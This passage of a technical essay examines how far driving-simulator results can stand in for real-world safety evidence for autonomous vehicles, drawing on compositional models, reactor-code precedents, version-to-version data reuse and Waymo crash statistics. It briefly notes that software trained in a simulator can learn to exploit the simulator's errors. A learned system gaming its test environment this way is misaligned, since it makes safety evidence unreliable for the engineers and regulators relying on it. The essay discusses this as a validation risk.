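Here d is the cost limit the robot met in training, and e(N) is the expected error in identifying the new environment from N real observations. More observations can reduce e(N), but the paper assumes L.

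### Testing the parts separately

Developers divide a driving simulator into models of the sensors, the vehicle's motion and the other road users, and check each model against real measurements. Testing one part is usually easier than testing the whole car. For example, a stationary camera can film a dummy in low sun, and a test bench can apply the same brake thousands of times.

Validating parts separately is attractive for rare failures because an unusual combination may consist of fairly ordinary parts. Suppose an accident requires low sun, a wet road and a child running out, which occur in 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000 scenarios respectively. If they are independent, all three occur together once in 100 million scenarios. But the developer can test the camera in low sun, the tyres on a wet road and the response to a running child with a few hundred tests of each. If the simulator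 combines the three correctly, it can predict an accident that nobody has seen.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove when this works. Each part needs a model that predicts a range of outputs, wide enough to contain whatever the real part does. For a brake, the proof goes roughly as follows:

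1. The hydraulic model gives a range of pressures that contains the real pressure.
2. The friction model turns every pressure in that range into a range of braking torques. One of those pressures is the real one, so the combined range contains the real torque.
3. If the torque affects the next command, that command also falls within a known range, and the first two steps apply again.

By the same reasoning, guarantees for the parts carry over to any system that connects them in series, in parallel or in feedback loops. Different teams can test their parts at different times, and nobody has to test the assembled system. But the predicted ranges widen as the parts are joined. In the experiment, the brake model built from connected parts predicted a wider range of torques than a model of the whole brake built with knowledge of its physics.

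The experiment also shows that a model fitted to a few tests can hold for some new combinations of conditions. The researchers ran a car brake on a test bench at different temperatures, with dry, wet and corroded surfaces, which allows 96 combinations. They fitted one model to six tests that together included each condition at least once, and its predictions enclosed the measurements from two further tests with new combinations. But both of those tests were dry and at ordinary temperatures, and no test braked a corroded disc in the wet.

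A statistical guarantee takes many more tests. If a model has d adjustable limits and the tester fits them to n tests, it encloses a new test with an average probability of at least

1 − d/(n + 1),

where d is the total over all the connected parts. The connected brake model has at least 21 such limits and only eight tests, so the formula guarantees nothing, and Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would take considerably more tests with more varied inputs. To leave out at most 9 cases in a million, a model with 21 limits would need about 2.3 million tests of each part. The tests must also resemble what the part will experience in the assembled car, with hard stops as frequent as in real use. A developer who deliberately tests many hard stops will learn more about them but can't use this formula.

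Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, make such ranges tighter and more reliable for several kinds of system, including an industrial robot. The usual practice of fitting a model to minimise its average error would not provide them.

The parts also differ in how much theory supports them. Mechanics describes the car's motion and optics describes much of what reaches the camera, but no comparable theory describes pedestrians. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulators usually represent people as simplified agents with predefined movements and basic reactions. Testing such an agent against everyday behaviour gives little evidence of how well it represents a person who turns back halfway across the road.

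### The precedent of reactor codes

Nuclear engineers have relied on tests of parts for decades. They cannot break the main cooling pipe of a working power station to see whether the emergency cooling protects the fuel, so regulators accept calculations from computer codes such as RELAP5 and TRACE. Engineers check these codes against separate-effects tests, which isolate one process, such as the flow of boiling water through a break or the rewetting of hot fuel rods. They also use integral tests, which reproduce the whole accident in a smaller plant. For these, the LOFT facility in Idaho used a 50-megawatt nuclear reactor. Japan's Large Scale Test Facility is as tall as a power station's cooling system but has 1/48 of its volume, and it uses electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

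In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out a procedure called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty for combining this evidence. Experts first rank the physical processes in a particular accident by importance. Engineers then check that the code models those processes, compare it with both kinds of test, and work out how the remaining errors affect the temperature of the fuel's metal casing. That temperature has to stay below the legal limit of about 1,200 °C with high probability.

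This is good evidence that a regulator can reasonably trust a simulation of an event nobody has observed at full scale. But the reactor engineers have an easier question. They specify the accident in advance and ask how hot the fuel will get, so they don't have to show that unknown accidents are rarer than 1 in 100,000. Conservation of mass, momentum and energy also governs their whole calculation, and learned perception has no comparably reliable theory.

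The experts' ranking can also be incomplete, and accurate models of the processes it lists may not reveal which accident to simulate. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, safety research concentrated on large pipe breaks. That accident began with a small leak of coolant through a stuck valve. The operators misread the leak, and research then shifted towards small leaks and human error.

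### Errors that arise between the parts

In *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism* (2010), the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that the parts of a complex simulation cannot always be judged separately. They say climate models are modular only in appearance, because modellers adjust the parts until the whole behaves well, and an adjustment in one part often compensates for an unknown fault in another. As a result, nobody can tell which part made the model succeed or fail.

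The same thing can happen in a driving simulator. Suppose the simulated camera reacts 50 milliseconds later than the real one, and the simulated brakes stop the car in 5% less distance. At 50 km/h, the delay adds 0.7 metres to the stopping distance and the brakes remove 0.7, so a track test of the whole car matches the simulation. At 100 km/h, the delay adds 1.4 metres but the brakes remove 2.8, so the virtual car stops 1.4 metres sooner than the real car would.

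Testing the camera and the brakes separately would reveal both errors, so this example supports testing parts as well as the whole. Car developers are better placed here than climate scientists, who can't rerun the Earth with a different atmosphere. The theorem by Lützow and colleagues also answers part of the objection, because compensating errors do no harm if each part's predicted range contains the real part's behaviour by itself.

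The theorem doesn't help when the simulator leaves out a connection. Low sun reflecting off a wet road can blind a camera that passed its tests in low sun on a dry one. Even if its camera and tyre models are both accurate, a simulator will miss this if it models the water's effect only on the tyres. In robotics, Aljalbout and colleagues note that rapid movements lower the battery's voltage, which weakens all the motors, but simulators rarely model the battery. They add that software trained in a simulator can learn to exploit its errors. Such software may seek out conditions in which the models fit together badly.

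Studies of driving simulators rarely trace how an error in one part of the simulator affects the result of a test. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. Even those 61 don't necessarily show which errors change the result.

### What regulators and safety assessors ask for

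Regulators accept simulation as evidence but ask developers to justify it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where countries agree on vehicle rules, has published guidelines for validating automated driving systems. Under these guidelines, developers should assess a simulator's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. They should validate the models of sensors, vehicle and surroundings, then the combined system, in scenarios that cover as much of the intended conditions of use as possible.

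Developers must also document the simulator's assumptions, limitations and uncertainties, so anyone who simulates scenarios outside the validated set has to argue that the simulator is still accurate there. The guidelines let an assessor see that argument, but they don't provide a formula for it or require a bound on the difference between simulated and real failure rates.

Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Europe, uses virtual tests in a more limited way. In one assessment, of passengers sitting on the far side of the car from a side impact, the manufacturer simulates impacts that a laboratory also reproduces physically. Simulations of further impacts count only if the simulated and measured signals match closely enough. The simulations must also pass numerical quality checks, such as whether energy is conserved.

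These further impacts closely resemble the tested ones, with the same car body and seats and the same kind of dummy, so there is good mechanical reason to expect the accuracy to carry over. The assessment also measures how well the car protects people in a given crash, much as the reactor codes predict the temperature in a given accident, so neither precedent shows how to validate a simulator that must also find the dangerous scenarios.

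### Evidence for the assumption

For braking and steering, this reply avoids the circularity. Evidence for the equations of motion comes from all of mechanics, and evidence for a friction model can come from any car with similar tyres. The developer doesn't have to wait for crashes to check a limit of 0.3 metres on the braking error. Testers can look for larger errors with worn tyres, cold brakes and loose gravel, and a single one would refute the limit. If they find none, the tests and the physics together can justify considerable confidence in the limit, though they don't prove it.

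For learned perception, the argument from validated parts and physics relies on an assumption about as hard to support as the original claim about the simulation-to-reality gap. The developer would have to show that the network makes the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones, including in glare and spray it has never been exposed to. No established theory predicts that it will.

A developer could use physics for the car's motion and real data for perception. The simulated close calls take up 4.35 of the permitted 10 failures in a million, which leaves about 5.65 in a million for scenarios where perception breaks the 0.3-metre limit. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 530,000 natural trials in which perception never breaks the limit to show that such scenarios are no more common than this. That is more than the 300,000 needed without a simulator, because the developer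 has already counted the simulated close calls as failures.

The trials might be cheaper, however, because cars with human drivers can record camera footage, and the developer can check afterwards whether the software would have detected everyone in the road. The recordings still have to include the rare situations, and they can't show how the software's actions would have changed what the cameras recorded next. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which tests on recordings and tests with the software in control gave different results about which inputs cause failures.

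## Reusing real failure data across software versions and vehicles

A simulator used to approve a single software version is redundant, because the real trials that validated it could have approved the vehicle directly. But developers keep releasing new versions, and one validated simulator might help approve many of them.

In the running example, testing ten versions directly takes 3 million natural trials without a failure. If one campaign of paired trials could validate the simulator for all ten, about 300,000 trials would be enough, or 333,000 if missed failures must stay below 9 in a million. The difference is larger if a developer wants 95% confidence in all ten claims together. Ten separate tests would then need 99.5% confidence each, or about 5.3 million trials in total. One paired campaign at 95% would still be enough, because the ten simulated claims all depend on the same limit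 on missed failures.

### Failures that move between versions

With R and S as before, and a subscript v for the software version, the probability of a missed failure is

m_v = Σ f(x) R_v(x) [1 − S_v(x)].

A campaign with version 1 puts an upper limit on m₁. To rely on that limit for version 2, the developer has to assume that m₂ is no larger than m₁. That would require the discrepancy to come from the simulated world rather than from the software version driving in it.

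For some errors this is nearly true. If the simulated brakes are 5% too strong, the virtual car stops too soon with every software version, so one set of brake measurements works for all ten. Learned perception is harder. Suppose version 1 fails to detect the child at dusk. The developer has recorded this failure and corrected the simulator's lighting, so the virtual car now crashes there too. Version 2 has a retrained camera network that detects the child but no longer recognises a cyclist whose reflective jacket shines in the headlights. This happens in 20 scenarios in a million. The simulator makes such jackets look too dull, so the virtual car detects the cyclist and stops.

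| | Child at dusk | Cyclist in a reflective jacket | Missed failures per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Crashes in both | Safe in both | 0 |
| Version 2 | Safe in both | Crashes only in reality | 20 |

A campaign of 333,000 pairs with version 1 would include about seven of these cyclists, and simulation and reality would agree on every one. The simulator showed the jackets incorrectly all along, but version 1 didn't depend on that detail. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) urges caution about data from earlier vehicles for the same reason, that even small software changes can shift the software's behaviour significantly. Releasing whichever candidate crashes least in the simulator also makes the problem worse, because it favours versions that benefit from the simulator's errors.

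The developer could spread the 333,000 pairs over all ten versions instead. If no pair contains a missed failure, the average rate across the ten is below 9 in a million, but a single version could still have a rate close to 90 in a million. To apply the result to an eleventh version, the developer must also assume that it resembles the first ten. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020) describes models from the nuclear industry that make this assumption formally, by treating the failure rates of old and new systems as independent draws from one distribution. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues object there that this similarity is often hard to demonstrate, especially for software.

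### Replaying old recordings

Recordings are more reusable than results. If the campaign saved the camera images, version 2 can process them, and the images of the seven cyclists will probably expose its fault. One set of recordings can test the perception of all ten versions, though not their driving. Old logs can also supply control variates for new tests, as in X4Val.

However, recordings lose their value as evidence once the developer has used them to fix faults. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, call this the pesticide paradox. Debugging software until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs those tests can find. Suppose a version has 20 faults, each of which causes a crash in one scenario in a million. A set of 300,000 recordings will expose about five of them. The developer fixes those five, replays the recordings and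 finds no failures, which seems to put the failure rate below 10 in a million. The true rate is still about 15 in a million, which only fresh recordings could reveal. Very rare faults can also be numerous. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Old logs may also lack details that a new assessment needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log that records only the number of errors doesn't show whether the monitor braked needlessly or let a dangerous manoeuvre through. They find that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.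 With better logs, analysts still have to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor hadn't intervened, so part of the "real" data depends on simulation.

### Testing successive versions with a lifetime guarantee

The Dejavu method mentioned earlier, from *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (November 2026), addresses several of these problems. It uses real data from the version already in service to decide whether a new version, trained in simulation, may replace it:

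1. The current version operates as usual, and the tester records its runs.
2. The developer trains a candidate in the simulator and then freezes it.
3. The tester weights each recorded cost, such as a safety violation, by how much likelier the candidate was than the current version to take the actions leading up to it. If the current version brakes in half of such situations and the candidate would brake in three quarters, a recorded braking action counts 1.5 times.
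4. A betting method like Chen and Weng's turns the weighted costs into an upper limit on the candidate's expected cost. The candidate goes into service if this limit is low enough.

The candidate never has to act in the real environment before it passes. The weights work only if the current version sometimes takes every action the candidate might take, so software that always responds the same way to a given situation would need some deliberate randomness.

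The guarantee covers every version ever deployed. If a developer tested ten unsafe candidates independently at 95% confidence, there could be a 40% chance of approving at least one. Dejavu keeps this risk from accumulating by dividing a fixed allowance for error among rounds of tests, one for each current version. The first round gets half the allowance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the total never exceeds the allowance. In the experiments, the allowance was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the possibility that the initial version was unsafe.

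After rejecting a candidate, the tester can reuse the recordings on the next one only if neither they nor the test results influenced its training or selection. This condition rules out the debugging loop in the example with 20 faults. Once a candidate passes, Dejavu discards the recordings and starts collecting new ones from the version now in service.

A poor simulator can increase the amount of real data needed, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. The amount depends on the slack, which is roughly the permitted cost minus the candidate's real expected cost. Suppose the permitted cost is 25 and the developer trains the candidate to stay below 15 in simulation. If the real cost could exceed the simulated cost by up to 4, the slack is at least 6. If it could exceed it by up to 7, the slack may be only 3, and the test may need two to four times as much data. A candidate that is really unsafe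 has negative slack, so more data won't make it pass, except through the errors the test permits.

In 20 training runs on each of three tasks, Dejavu stayed within its guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method that trained directly in the production environment earned the most reward but often deployed unsafe versions. All the tests were in simulation and involved fairly common unwanted events, such as exceeding a speed limit.

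For rare crashes, the paper's own formula gives a discouraging answer. Let the cost be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 10 in a million and a 5% error level. Even a candidate that never crashes and behaves exactly like the current version needs, on average, at least

2 × ln 20 × 100,000 ≈ 600,000

recorded scenarios. If the weights can reach 10, because the candidate sometimes acts differently, the minimum is about 6 million. A perfect simulator wouldn't reduce either figure. The advantage is that the current version can collect these data during normal service, but someone must first have shown that it is safe.

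### "No worse than" the previous version

A developer who can't transfer the data to a new version may still have grounds for some confidence in it. If the old version drove safely for years and the new one is probably no worse, the old record should count as some evidence that the new one is safe. Regulators already accept similar arguments. French railway law, for example, requires changes to leave a system at least as safe as before.

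Littlewood, Salako and colleagues were the first to analyse this argument with conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. The conservative version needs only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and gives the least favourable result across all priors consistent with them.

One of their results concerns an old system whose failure rate p_old is known exactly. If the assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as

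c × p_old + (1 − c) × 1.

The second term covers the case where a harmful change makes the system fail every time. With 90% confidence, the bound is at least 10%, however good the old system was.

They also warn against using the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one, even if the new one is certainly better. Suppose the old system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 10 trials or 1 in 1,000, and engineers reduce the higher rate to 1 in 100. After 100 trials without a failure, the old prior gives an expected rate of about 1 in 1,000, but the correct prior gives 3.6 in 1,000. Using the old prior makes the estimate too low because a system that fails once in 10 trials would almost certainly have failed during the test, while one that fails once in 100 could easily have passed.

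The precise meaning of "no worse" also matters. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) compares two versions of the belief. In one, an assessor believes that in 90% of cases the new method produces a system at least as safe as the old method does. More evidence that the old system is safe can then eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because an exceptionally good old system is harder to match. In one example, this happened after about 500 million demands without a failure.

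The stronger belief is that the new system is no worse with probability φ, whatever the old system's failure rate turns out to be. With unlimited failure-free experience of the old system, the lowest possible confidence that the new one meets a target p is then

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Here n is the number of failure-free trials of the new system, and ε is a stricter failure rate that the assessor already thinks both systems may achieve. Before any new trials, the confidence is φ. In the running example, with φ at 90% and ε at 1 in a million, the developer would need about 83,000 trials of the new version to reach 95% confidence. Without an old version to learn from, a developer who initially gave the system even odds of achieving ε would need about 327,000.

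Justifying φ is difficult. Adding an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe stop should mean the car fails only in scenarios where it failed before, so a high φ is reasonable if such a stop is always safe. Retraining a camera network gives no such assurance, as the cyclist example showed. When failures are this rare, confirming that earlier updates were harmless, so that a developer could cite them as evidence, would take the trials the developer hoped to save.

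Zhao and colleagues suggest applying the same reasoning to simulators. The simulated world takes the place of the old system, and φ becomes the confidence that the real failure rate is no higher than the simulated one, so φ now includes the uncertainty about the gap between simulation and reality. Until real trials begin, even unlimited failure-free simulation would raise confidence in the real car only to φ.

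The method is easier to justify when the software stays the same and only the conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven through a winter and now faces summer, when dangerous scenarios make up 9% of driving, down from 14% in winter. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and additional winter data bring diminishing gains. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

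### Rare situations recorded by ordinary cars

Other vehicles can show how often the developer's software will meet a given situation, though not how often it fails. Simulation allows ordinary vehicles to cover many of the road miles needed to observe rare events, but as Koopman, Kane and Black point out, it doesn't reduce the number of miles needed.

Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 100 million miles. A fleet must drive about 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once, whether people or software are driving. A driverless fleet of 100 cars might need years for this, but a million ordinary cars with cameras, each driving 1,000 miles a month, would need nine days. All ten software versions can use the result, because how often the situation arises depends mainly on the roads and the people using them.

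These data improve the estimate of f(x), the frequency of each scenario, and add situations that engineers hadn't thought to simulate. This would help a developer with too few recordings to include every kind of dangerous event. But a recording of an ordinary driver avoiding a fallen ladder doesn't show whether the new software would have avoided it.

### Simulators fitted to recorded crashes

Developers can also use human crash records to make simulated traffic more realistic. In 2023, Yan and colleagues published a simulated driving environment designed to match the statistics of real traffic. Zhao and colleagues cite it as an example of judging a simulator by comparing the distributions of real and synthetic data. The later comparison with Michigan crash records, described above, applied the same idea to crash rates.

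*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system called CrashSim. An AI model first looks for a plausible conflict in a recorded scene of ordinary traffic. The system then retrieves a similar case from a small library of reconstructed crashes and uses it to guide the simulated vehicles. Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to produce more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes.

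They compared the mix of generated crash types with American crash statistics. Across five broad categories, the total variation distance was 0.093, so about 9% of the generated crashes would have to change category to match the real mix. Across sixteen narrower types, they report a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is also zero for identical distributions, of 0.078. Emergency braking and swerving took up 22% of the generated crash sequences and 32% of real ones. Without the crash library, the generated share fell to 12%.

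This is good agreement for a tool that exposes weaknesses in driving software, but it leaves much uncertainty about the failure rate. The measures compare the mix of crash types, not how often crashes occur. The simulation could also completely miss a type that makes up 5% of real crashes, and this would add only 0.05 to the total variation distance.

Human crash records are the right data for simulating the other drivers, who are human and sometimes brake late. But they contain no cases of failures specific to a learned system, such as braking for a ghost object in lidar data or misclassifying a bright jacket as a reflection.

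Waymo's record up to March 2026 shows how much the mix of crashes can differ between driverless cars and human drivers. Among crashes in which an airbag inflated, Waymo's cars had 11 with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had about 206 over the same distance in the same areas. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 28 and 48. Front-to-rear crashes made up about 42% of Waymo's airbag crashes but only 13% of the human ones. Across the seven groups that Waymo lists, the total variation distance between the two mixes is about 0.57, or six times the distance between CrashSim and real human crashes. The comparison is rough, since the categories differ and Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. But a simulator could reproduce the human mix perfectly and still be a poor model of how driverless cars crash.

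### What large fleets can measure

A large driverless fleet can supply the missing data about its own failures. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, and found 841 fewer injury crashes (82%) than human drivers would have had. An independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

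The fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. If a scenario lasts about a mile, the fleet completes 300,000 natural trials every 13 hours. A company with such a fleet could test each new version against a target of 1 in 100,000 in less than a day, without validating a simulator. But those trials would take place on public roads, so the company would still need other evidence before releasing a version.

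Such a fleet can also check its simulator against real crashes. Waymo's figures imply about 156 injury crashes by March 2026. If a simulator reproduced all of them, and they were a fair sample, engineers could be 95% confident that the overlap between real and simulated failures was at least 98%. They would have to recreate each situation without building the crash into it, and run the software version that was driving at the time. Even then, the result might not hold for the next version.

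There is much less evidence on the worst outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes in 271 million miles. That is enough to show the rate is well below the human one. But even if a simulator reproduced all three, the overlap could still be as low as 37%.

Smaller groups of crashes are even harder to interpret. By March, Waymo's cars had been in eight head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, compared with an expected 11 for human drivers, a difference that chance could explain. In Atlanta they had been in no crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would have been expected to have only about 1.2 over the same distance. At the human rate, there would be a 29% chance of having none.

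Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. For deaths alone, Kalra and Paddock called for 275 million miles, slightly more than the June analysis covers in total. At the fleet's spring 2026 pace, a single software version would need more than 16 months to drive that far.
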